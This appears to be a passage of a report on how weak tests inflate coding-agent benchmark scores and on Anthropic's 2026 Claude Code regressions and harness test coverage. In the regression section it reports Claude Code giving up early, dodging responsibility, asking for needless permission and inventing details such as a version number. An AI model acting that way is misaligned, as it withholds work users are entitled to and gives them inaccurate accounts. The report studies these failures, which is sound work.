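2. Trae's version of `escape()` is correct, so the test passes.
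3. No test sends text in the new format through `urlize()`, so the outdated conversion never has to handle it.
4. When such text reaches `urlize()` on a real website, the link comes out wrong.

The tests could execute every line of `escape()` and still miss this fault. To catch it, a test has to send text through both functions and check the final link. The reference patch passes such a test and Trae's patch fails it.

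### Patches that behave differently from the reference

To find errors that even the projects' full test suites miss, Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests on which an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results. They ran each test 20 times with each patch to exclude those with unstable results. They found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the reference patches.

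A differing patch may still be correct, since an issue rarely specifies everything. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not say what should happen. They estimated that 11% of accepted patches were wrong by extrapolating from the 22 and adding the patches that only the projects' other tests had caught. That would inflate the agents' scores by about 6.4 points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same arithmetic would give about 31%. *Probe to Generate* cites the 29.6% as the share of incorrect patches, but the manual review does not support that claim.

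One of the wrong patches, for the algebra library SymPy, closely resembles the full-disk fault in the invented migration. It had a clause to catch `SympifyError`, a name the code had not defined. No test caused an error there, so Python never looked up the name and the patch passed.

### UTBoost's 36 tasks with insufficient tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was the first to generate extra tests for SWE-bench automatically. A language model finds the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belong, and writes the tests. UTBoost runs them on the reference patch and on agents' patches that passed the original tests. When the results differ, two people check whether the original tests were at fault.

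The method found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 23 in the subset SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with some in both. In seaborn-3010, a function that fits curves to data has to handle missing values. The original test uses data in which both *x* and *y* have missing values. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. Its patch passed the original test but failed when only *x* had missing values.

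Altogether, Yu, Zhu and colleagues counted 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted, 169 of them in SWE-bench Verified. Some had failed an existing test, but the grader missed the failure because its parser made mistakes when a test's entry in the log ran over two lines. In one Django task, the parser recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. In SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches and a repaired parser exposed 79, with a small overlap.

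UTBoost needs an agent's patch for comparison, so it can examine only tasks that at least one agent has apparently solved. It also finds only the gaps in the tests that those patches expose.

### Deliberately wrong versions of the reference patch

Li, Xu and colleagues avoid this dependence on agents by making wrong patches themselves. Their tool, PROBE, starts with the functions that the reference patch changed. It applies 32 kinds of mechanical edit to them, such as replacing a condition with "false" or swapping "and" for "or". It also prompts a language model for plausible but slightly incorrect versions that are likely to pass the existing tests. After filtering out versions that seemed to behave like the original, the researchers ran the benchmark's tests on the rest.

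At least one altered version passed the tests in 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%. This figure measures how often the tests can miss an error. It isn't the rate at which agents make such errors, because the model that wrote the altered versions could read the tests and was trying to get past them, while an agent on SWE-bench can't see them. Finding that rate requires checking agents' own patches.

More than half of the surviving versions had altered a condition. Among the 209 that came from mechanical edits, 55 had replaced a condition with "false", which switches off one branch completely. The tests had either never needed that branch or never checked its effects. Two of the researchers examined a sample of 77 tasks and sorted the gaps into four kinds:

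| Gap in the tests | Share of sampled tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 55.8% | A database fix handles several security settings, but the test tries only one |
| Changed path never run | 19.5% | The test covers a custom setting but not the default |
| Result checked too loosely | 16.9% | The test compares the contents of pages but not the type of object returned |
| Missing surroundings | 7.8% | The test never starts with a password variable already set |

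The last kind is the rarest in the sample, but it may be the hardest to notice before wider use because the test machine is cleaner than the machines that will run the code.

PROBE then has a language model write a test for each gap. It keeps a test only if the reference patch passes and at least one wrong version fails. The test must also pass on rewritten copies of the reference patch that behave identically but have, for example, different variable names or rearranged conditions. Otherwise, it might reject a correct patch merely for looking different. PROBE produced 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. These raised the share of branches executed in those tasks' changed code from 41.7% to 51.2%, leaving nearly half untested.

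The new tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points, averaging 6.6. They rejected 329 patches, about 9% of those that had passed. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure twice, the average score fell by 7.1 and 6.2 points, so the result does not depend on one particular set of tests.

### The two stages of SWE-ABS

The largest estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. Their first stage looks for code that the fix affects but the tests don't execute. A language model writes an initial set of tests and revises any that depend too closely on the reference patch. The next step is program slicing, which starts from the changed lines and follows the data in both directions. Suppose a patch changes the line that calculates a discount. The backward slice contains the line that looks up the customer's status, because the discount depends on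 it. The forward slice contains the line that subtracts the discount from the price. SWE-ABS then computes

coverage = relevant lines that the tests execute / all relevant lines

and asks the model to write tests for the lines that remain.

A test can execute a line without detecting an error in it. In the second stage, a model therefore writes patches that are wrong but pass the existing tests. In one example, a data format uses the word "NO" to mark a missing value, and capitalisation shouldn't matter. The reference patch converts each word to capitals before comparing it, while the wrong patch accepts only "NO" and "no". The original tests use only those two spellings, so both patches pass, but the wrong one fails a new test that uses "No". A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether each invented patch behaves differently from the reference. SWE-ABS adds a test to reject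 any wrong patch that passes, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent patch.

Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the final tests to 11,041 accepted patches from 30 agents and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The rejections came from 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points.

Aiming tests at unexecuted lines through slicing added little. The initial model-written tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks, slicing raised the number to 198, and the invented wrong patches raised it to 251. Slicing also stays within a single function or class. It can reach `urlize()` in the Django example only because the reference patch changed that function too. Both slicing and PROBE would miss a dependent function that the developers had not changed.

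The 19.8% is also less certain than it looks. The researchers found by manual inspection that 53 tasks had new tests that required details of the reference patch, and they corrected those tests. Leaving these tasks out reduces the average fall in scores to 11.2 points. Some of the other rejections involve requirements that the issue left open. In django-10973, for example, developers wanted Django to pass a database password in a different way. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail if the password was entered as a number. The original test used only a text password. The issue does not cover whether numbers are legitimate passwords in that setting, so it is unclear how serious this error is.

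Several agents appear in both of the 2026 studies, which makes the effect of the tests visible:

| Agent | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
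| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

Changing the tests moves these agents' scores by 12 to 17 points, while a typical score varies by only about 1.5 points between runs. It also changes their ranking, with live-SWE-agent overtaking Trae under SWE-ABS. These agents are from 2025, and later models may make fewer such errors, but the original tests would still have the same gaps.

### Faults in SWE-bench Pro

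Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks span several programming languages and require larger changes. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 of them, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation after an audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. In one review of these tasks, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In another, five software engineers examined each task. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers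 judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates from these counts that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Tests that cover too little of the requested feature were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) according to the agent review and 9.4% (about 69 tasks) according to the engineers. SWE-ABS found gaps in a much larger share, 97 of its 150 tasks, but it counted every task in which a new test rejected at least one accepted patch. OpenAI's reviewers looked only at flagged tasks and judged whether the fault was serious enough to spoil the task. They could also classify a task under another main fault, such as a misleading description.

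### Tests that reject correct patches

The audit also found overly strict tests, which cause the opposite error: they can reject correct patches. In the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. An agent can solve the problem with a differently named function and still fail. In sympy-18199, the tests cover three issues but the agent receives a description of only one.

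OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs each. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower among easier tasks, since OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed.

The two kinds of error can partly cancel out. If *s* is the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, *a* the chance that a wrong patch passes and *b* the chance that a correct patch fails, then

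reported score = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Suppose an agent correctly solves 300 of 500 tasks, and the tests reject 10% of its correct patches and accept 25% of its wrong ones. It gets credit for 270 correct patches and 50 wrong ones, so its reported score is 64%, close to the true 60%. But the tests misjudged 80 patches, and 16% of the patches they accepted are wrong. For a team that uses the accepted patches, that 16% matters more than the score.

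A stricter test suite is not always better, because a test that failed every patch would reject the correct ones along with the incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines the tests that agents write and rely on when deciding whether their work is finished. Using correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks, it finds that a test's ability to reject incorrect patches does not ensure reliable validation.

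### Maintainers' judgements

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can notice faults that no test checks for. They also reject working code for other reasons, so not every rejection is evidence of weak tests.

For *Research Update* in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and one of those four had a fault in its main behaviour. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. The reviewers estimated that such patches would take an average of 26 minutes to repair. The study mainly shows that the developers' tests did not check documentation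 or style. Four passing patches are too few to estimate reliably how often the tests miss wrong behaviour.

In a larger study in 2026, METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches for 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. To measure how strict they were, METR included human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, their acceptance rate for AI patches was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

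METR asked maintainers for their main reason for rejecting each patch and distinguished patches that failed to solve the problem, patches that broke other code and patches of poor quality. Better tests could catch only the first two kinds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would once have failed the tests had only quality problems, and the step to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved quality. Because the 24-point gap includes rejections for quality, it overestimates how often patches behave wrongly. The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally can.

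### More runs with the same tests

Averaging over many runs removes the random part of a score's error and leaves the part that the tests cause. If weak tests raise the score by *B* points and single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average squared error after *n* runs is

*B*² + σ²/*n*

Only the second term shrinks. Suppose an agent truly solves 70% of tasks but the tests give it an average score of 72.4%. The difference of 2.4 points is modest, and equals the average drop that UTBoost's tests caused when Li, Xu and colleagues ran them on their ten agents. With σ at 1.5 points, the typical 95% intervals for run-to-run variation are:

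| Runs per task | Typical interval | Includes the true 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.5% to 75.3% | Yes |
| 10 | 71.5% to 73.3% | No |
| 100 | 72.1% to 72.7% | No |

After one run, a reader would still consider the true value possible. After ten, the reader would rule it out.

Incorrect patches that pass the tests can inflate pass@k more than pass@1, because pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, but 5% of its wrong patches pass the tests. Its pass@1 on that task is 5%, its pass@5 is 23% and its pass@10 is 40%, although every patch is wrong. Pass^k, which requires all k attempts to pass, is misleading when an agent repeats a mistake the tests don't catch. An agent that always overlooks `urlize()` passes django-11276 on every run, so it looks perfectly reliable.

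Improving the tests is often cheaper than running the agent again. SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 per task in model fees, while one more run of a typical agent costs about $3 per task at the median price Ndzomga found. The team with 10,000 files to migrate could start more simply, by taking a few correctly migrated files, breaking a rarely used branch in each, such as the code that handles a full disk, and running its grading tests. If the tests still pass, further runs of the agent won't reveal that kind of fault.

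## Three Claude Code regressions that testing missed

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had gotten worse. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and described them on April 23 in a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. All three changes had passed the company's checks before release.

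| Change | In effect | Models affected | What testing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | How much users would mind the loss |
| Caching change with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions that continue after an hour's pause |
| Limit on answer length | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A drop on an evaluation outside the chosen set |

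Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints followed no clear pattern. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

### Lower reasoning effort

Claude models can reason in writing before they act, and an effort setting controls how much. Claude Code's default for Opus 4.6 was originally high, but some users reported that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic tested medium effort, found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and made it the default. It explained why in a notice in the program.

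Anthropic had therefore measured the loss, but not how users would weigh it against the shorter wait. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. After further complaints, the company made high the default again.

A small average loss can also be a large loss for some people. Suppose medium effort makes no difference on 90% of tasks but lowers the success rate by 20 points on the hardest 10%. The average falls by only 2 points, but the success rate falls by 20 points for someone who uses the agent only for those hard tasks. Running the same evaluation more times would only measure the 2-point drop more precisely.

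Anthropic could have tested whether users would accept the trade by making medium effort the default for a random group and comparing that group's complaints and cancellations with everyone else's. The number of people who switched back to high would have been a poor measure, because most users keep a default whether or not they like it.

### A limit on answer length

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing it, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing and a chosen set of evaluations showed no regression.

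During the later investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both dropped 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the limit.

Anthropic doesn't say what that evaluation tested or how many runs it included. With the noise typical of SWE-bench Verified, detecting a three-point drop reliably takes about four runs of each version on all 500 tasks. Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of showing a drop that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The drop in Anthropic's evaluation is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared with two models.

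The limit caused problems in combination with other changes to the instructions. A team that tests each new line by adding it alone to the old instructions can miss these problems. Ablation can find them because engineers remove one new line and leave the others in place.

### Reasoning deleted on every turn

Claude Code resends the conversation with every request, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for its edits stay in context. Anthropic's servers cache the processed text for a limited time, which makes the next request cheaper and faster.

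Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the problem with long pauses in a reply to Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB. After a pause of more than an hour, the cache no longer holds the conversation, and the servers must process all of it again. In an extreme case, they must process over 900,000 tokens, a significant part of a user's allowance. The team tried advising users to clear old conversations. It also tried removing old tool results, messages or reasoning, and removing the reasoning worked best.

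On the first request after an hour's pause, Claude Code was supposed to tell the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning, then go back to keeping all new reasoning. Instead, a bug made it repeat the instruction on every later request.

Suppose the model writes one block of reasoning per turn, calling them A, B and C after the pause:

| Message after the pause | New reasoning the model should receive | New reasoning it received |
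|---|---|---|
| First | None yet | None yet |
| Second | A | A |
| Third | A and B | B |
| Fourth | A, B and C | C |

For example, in block A the agent works out that a slow loop must stay because another program depends on the order of its results. Two messages later, the user asks for faster code. The agent still has the code and the record of its edits, but not its reason for keeping the loop, so it may remove the loop.

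If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the message started a new turn, and the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The deletions also caused further cache misses, which Anthropic believes explain separate reports that usage limits were running out too quickly. The change was meant to save tokens on one request, but it probably made many later requests use up more of those limits.

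### Checks that the caching bug passed

The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. It involved Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who saw only one of these could easily miss it.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One concerned message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested external builds. They needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

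Some users routinely resumed sessions after a long pause, which Anthropic described as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open at once and estimated spending more time prompting in them than in recently started ones. In the Hacker News thread of the same name, the user karsinkk described planning a job with the agent, leaving it to work for 10 to 15 minutes, and often not returning for over an hour.

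### A test with a simulated clock

A test for this bug doesn't have to wait an hour or call a real model. It could work as follows:

1. Start a session with a clock that the test controls and a stand-in for the API that returns fixed replies with labelled reasoning.
2. Send two messages, then move the clock forward by 61 minutes.
3. Send a message and check that the older reasoning is gone. The stand-in replies with reasoning A.
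4. Send a second message without another long pause. The stand-in replies with reasoning B.
5. Send a third message and check that both A and B would reach the model.

With the bug, the last check fails because reasoning block A is missing. A test that ended after the first message would pass, since clearing old reasoning at that point is correct. One that ended after the second message and checked only for new reasoning would also pass, because A is still the latest block. The test therefore needs at least two more turns after the one that resumes the session.

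Claude Code sent the API an instruction to discard the reasoning, so Claude Code's own copy of the conversation might still contain A. The stand-in for the API should therefore carry out that instruction as the real API would, and the test should examine what remains. The same process must keep running throughout the test, because the faulty setting lasted only as long as the process. Developers should also repeat the test with each way users can display reasoning, since one of them hid the bug.

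Two variations are worth adding, one in which the user sends a message during a tool call and another in which the pause lasts 59 minutes and the program should clear nothing.

Ten thousand fresh ten-minute sessions could not replace this test, because none of them contains the hour-long pause that triggers the bug. Leaving the sessions open overnight would help only if someone later continued them.

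Sessions modelled on real use would trigger the bug, but a score based on the finished code could still miss it, because an agent can sometimes reconstruct lost reasoning from the code. The clock test detects the missing reasoning directly and gives the same result every time, so one run is enough.

### User reports and an outside tracker

An independent group, MarginLab, was already watching for regressions. It ran the newest version of Claude Code every day on part of SWE-Bench-Pro, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. On April 6, when the lower effort default and the caching bug were both in effect, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was still "Nominal".

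The tracker's average did fall slightly, from 57% in March to 55%, according to *Claude Regressions*. The lower effort could have caused such a small dip, but so could other changes or chance. The caching bug is a less likely cause, since benchmark runs don't normally include a user who leaves for an hour and comes back.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she found the agent was doing less research before it edited code. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that cases of the agent giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission rose from zero in early March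 to about ten a day.

Laurenzo linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning, but Anthropic later identified three causes and that change was not among them. The logs were good evidence that behaviour had changed, but much weaker evidence of why.

Anthropic could sometimes narrow down the cause by combining a report with its own records. Cherny, writing as bcherny, described reading five transcripts from one user. The user's sessions were all set to high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The turns in which the agent had invented details, such as a version number, contained no reasoning. Cherny suspected a separate feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn.

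Individual impressions are less reliable because an unchanged agent's results also vary from run to run. Anthropic initially attributed the complaints to deliberate changes listed in its public changelog, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026).

Reports also depend on someone watching the agent. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. In an unattended migration of 10,000 files, the agent could make faulty changes to many files before anyone noticed.

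### The server bugs of 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the year before, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The episode involved three bugs in the systems that run its models. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. This bug affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how traffic was distributed raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had far more trouble than others.

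Another bug affected how the system chose the next token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. An earlier workaround had hidden it, much as the display change later hid the caching bug.

Anthropic did not get adequate warning from benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

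After the 2026 postmortem, the Hacker News user data-ottawa asked why those measures had not caught the new regressions. The postmortem doesn't address this. One possible reason is that an evaluation can test the production model without using the Claude Code harness, where all three new problems arose. Even an evaluation that uses the harness would miss the caching bug unless it included a long pause.

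### What the 2026 remedies could detect

Anthropic announced several changes to its testing, each suited to different faults:

| Remedy | What it could detect | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Broad evaluations of every instruction change on each model, with ablations | Drops like the one from the length limit | Faults that need an unusual session |
| More staff using the exact public build | Faults that internal experiments hide | Situations that staff rarely encounter |
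| Code review with access to more repositories | Errors that span several systems | Deliberate choices that users dislike |
| Gradual rollout and a longer trial period | Problems that appear only in real use | Rare faults, or harm that nobody measures |

The evidence for better code review is a test on the changes that introduced the caching bug. With access to the necessary repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on harmless changes.

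Using the public build would have removed the effect of the internal queuing experiment but would not have reliably exposed the caching bug, because the display change suppressed that bug in most command-line sessions of external builds too.

A gradual rollout gives a change to a small share of users first. If Anthropic chooses those users at random, it can compare them with everyone else over the same period, which separates the effect of that change from the effects of anything else happening then. Suppose 1% of users normally complain in a given week and a faulty change raises this to 1.5%. Anthropic would need about 7,700 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each stage must also last long enough for people to leave their sessions and return, so a half-hour stage could not reveal the caching bug, however many users it included.

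Some faults show up more clearly in metrics than in user complaints. *Bedrock Invoke prompt caching incident* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a July fault in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to model providers. The answers stayed correct, but for the customers who reported the problem, the cache hit rate in active Claude Code sessions fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Anthropic's bug also caused repeated cache misses, so comparing hit rates during a gradual rollout might have exposed it before users noticed the forgetfulness.

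Anthropic promised to gradually roll out changes that could trade off against intelligence. This protects users only if engineers recognise that risk beforehand, which is harder when a change is meant purely to save time or tokens.

Anthropic does not appear to have published results on whether the remedies worked. It has since described how the Claude Code team reviews code now that Claude writes about 90% of it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The caching bug had also passed multiple reviews, so this is not evidence that fewer regressions reach users.

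## Which branches the tests of ten open-source agents reach

Claude Code's caching bug survived because no test ran the harness through the sequence of events that triggered it. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the existing test suites of ten popular open-source agents to measure how much of the harness the tests reach, focusing on the code that depends on the model's output. On average, the tests executed 44% of that code's lines and 41% of its branches.

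These are the developers' own automated tests, which usually replace the model with a stand-in, so the figures don't describe benchmark runs. A trial with a real model may reach some branches that the developers' tests miss, but only if the model happens to produce output that triggers them.

### One malformed tool call

A tool call is a piece of text in which the model names a tool and gives its arguments, usually in JSON, a notation for structured data. The harness has to interpret this text before it can act on it. A simple harness might handle requests to read a file like this:

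```python
def handle_read(arguments):
    try:
        args = json.loads(arguments)
    except json.JSONDecodeError:
        return "Error: the arguments are not valid JSON"
    if "path" not in args:
        return "Error: no path given"
    return read_file(args["path"])
```

If the model writes `{"path": "setup.py"}`, the function reads the file. If the model leaves out the closing brace, `json.loads` raises an error and execution goes to the `except` branch. If the model writes `{"file": "setup.py"}`, the JSON is valid but the check for `path` fails, and the function returns the second error message. If the model formats every call in a trial correctly, neither error branch runs, however many tasks the trial includes.

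Such outputs do cause failures in real use. For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 255 reports of bugs that occur only when a model produces a particular output and the harness mishandles it. The reports came from the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI and from LangChain and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents. In one CrewAI case, the model tried to ask another agent a question but left out that agent's name. The harness filled in `None`, Python's empty value, and the user received only a raw Python error.

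The harness largely determines what happens after an unexpected argument. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such reports described a crash, because the toolkit often passes the Python error straight on. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so it can try again, and in 13 of 29 reports the agent got stuck repeating itself.

Xiong and colleagues count a statement as model-dependent if its data, or whether it runs, depends directly or indirectly on what a model call returned. Their analysis program marks every place where the harness calls a model, then follows the returned values through assignments, function calls and message objects until it finds no more dependent code. All code in `handle_read` would count, but code that loads the user's settings would not. On average, model-dependent code makes up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches.

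### Coverage from 7% to 83%

The averages conceal large differences between agents. The table gives the results for model-dependent code, and its last column is the mutation score.

| Agent | Lines executed | Branches executed | Planted bugs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35% |
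| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | 44% | 41% | 34% |

The two agents with the lowest branch coverage do research. Tests for the six that write or review code (Kimi Code, Roo Code, OpenHands, Aider, SWE-agent and PR-Agent) cover an average of 53% of branches.

More tests don't guarantee higher coverage. Kimi Code's 595 tests reach 83% of these branches, while the 2,646 tests of OpenHands, a project of similar size, reach 53%. Projects divide their tests differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

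Xiong and colleagues argue that model-dependent code receives too little attention for its importance. The evidence that developers neglect it more than other code is mixed. In eight of the ten agents, tests execute a smaller share of lines in model-dependent code than in the whole project. But average branch coverage is slightly higher in model-dependent code (41%) than in the whole project (37%). Developers seem to leave much of the harness untested, whether or not it handles model output.

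### The decisions that tests seldom reach

The researchers also randomly sampled 700 decisions in the model-dependent code and checked which outcomes the tests had executed. In the example, the check on `path` has two outcomes, since the argument can be present or missing. Tests had executed every outcome of 26% of the decisions and some outcomes of another 25%, but had never reached the other half.

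The tests fully covered 38% of decisions about tool calls, the highest share of any category. They fully covered only 14% of orchestration decisions, which choose the next step or agent, and never reached 63%. Error recovery was little better, at 18%. The sample contains only 51 error-recovery decisions, so the true share could be from about 10% to 30%, but even 30% is low for code meant to handle failures.

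This is probably because some inputs are much easier to write than others. A tool has a defined list of arguments, so a developer can easily write valid and invalid calls. A check on whether a command is allowed is even easier to test, because the test can set the answer. Half of these checks were fully covered. An orchestration decision may depend on what several agents did many steps earlier, so a test has to recreate that history first. But the sample pools all ten agents, so orchestration may also look worse because much of it comes from poorly tested projects.

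Other surveys find similar priorities. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable components such as tools and workflow code, and only about 1% of tests involved prompts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) reports that developers test multi-step tool use much less systematically than they run conventional regression tests.

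### Scripted fake models in Kimi Code

A test double replaces something that would make a test slow or unpredictable. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) lists five types, including mocks and fakes. For an agent, the most useful double is a fake model that returns scripted replies.

To test the first error branch in `handle_read`, a developer could script three replies:

1. A request to read `setup.py` with the closing brace missing.
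2. The same request in valid JSON.
3. A message that ends the run.

The test would check that the harness sent the error message back after the first reply, read the file once after the second, and stopped after the third.

With a real model, it could take many runs to reach this branch. Suppose the model writes invalid JSON once in 10,000 calls and makes 31 calls per run, the average in the ten-run experiment on SWE-bench Verified. A team would need about 970 runs for a 95% chance of executing the branch at least once. The script executes it every time, which raises the trigger probability *q* to 1.

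A fake model is useful only if it enforces the same rules as the real service, such as the rule that each tool call in the history must have a matching result. Chen and colleagues describe a Gemini CLI bug in which a long session broke this rule and the service rejected every further request. A fake model that accepted any history would have let the session continue, so the test would have passed despite the bug.

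Xiong and colleagues call these rules contracts and attribute much of Kimi Code's high coverage to reusable test code that follows them. In this code, helper functions build fake replies with all the required fields, scripted models produce valid sequences of replies, and local servers imitate the network connection to a model provider. To test a new branch, a developer can start from a valid situation and change one detail.

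OpenClaw's tests also contain many mocks, but developers have mostly improvised them for individual tests. To reach a branch deep in the program, a developer has to work out again which data, callbacks and earlier events the code needs. This may explain why OpenClaw's tests reach only 51% of the branches. But OpenClaw also has five times as much code as Kimi Code and coordinates several agents, so it is probably harder to test anyway.

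A test with even a faithful fake model can confirm that the harness returned an error message, but it can't show whether a real model would interpret the message correctly and recover. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls for test doubles that also simulate how tool descriptions affect an agent's reasoning.

Test doubles for tools can also be too simple to reproduce a bug. In one Codex bug, the harness stopped a command that had timed out, but a second process started by the command kept running and held the command's output channel open. The harness then waited indefinitely for the output to end. A fake command that only reported a timeout would have executed the timeout branch without causing the hang. The test needs a real command that starts a second process and leaves it running.

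### HarnessTester's generated tests

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester to write such tests automatically. It works in a cycle:

1. Run the existing tests and find model-dependent code that they don't execute.
2. Ask a language model to write a test for some of this code, with instructions to respect the contracts. For example, the test must create the history that the code expects and install its doubles where the code will actually use them.
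3. Let the model look up definitions in the project. If the code expects an `Action` object, the model can request its definition and see which fields it needs.
4. Run the test, let the model improve it, and continue with the code that is still uncovered.

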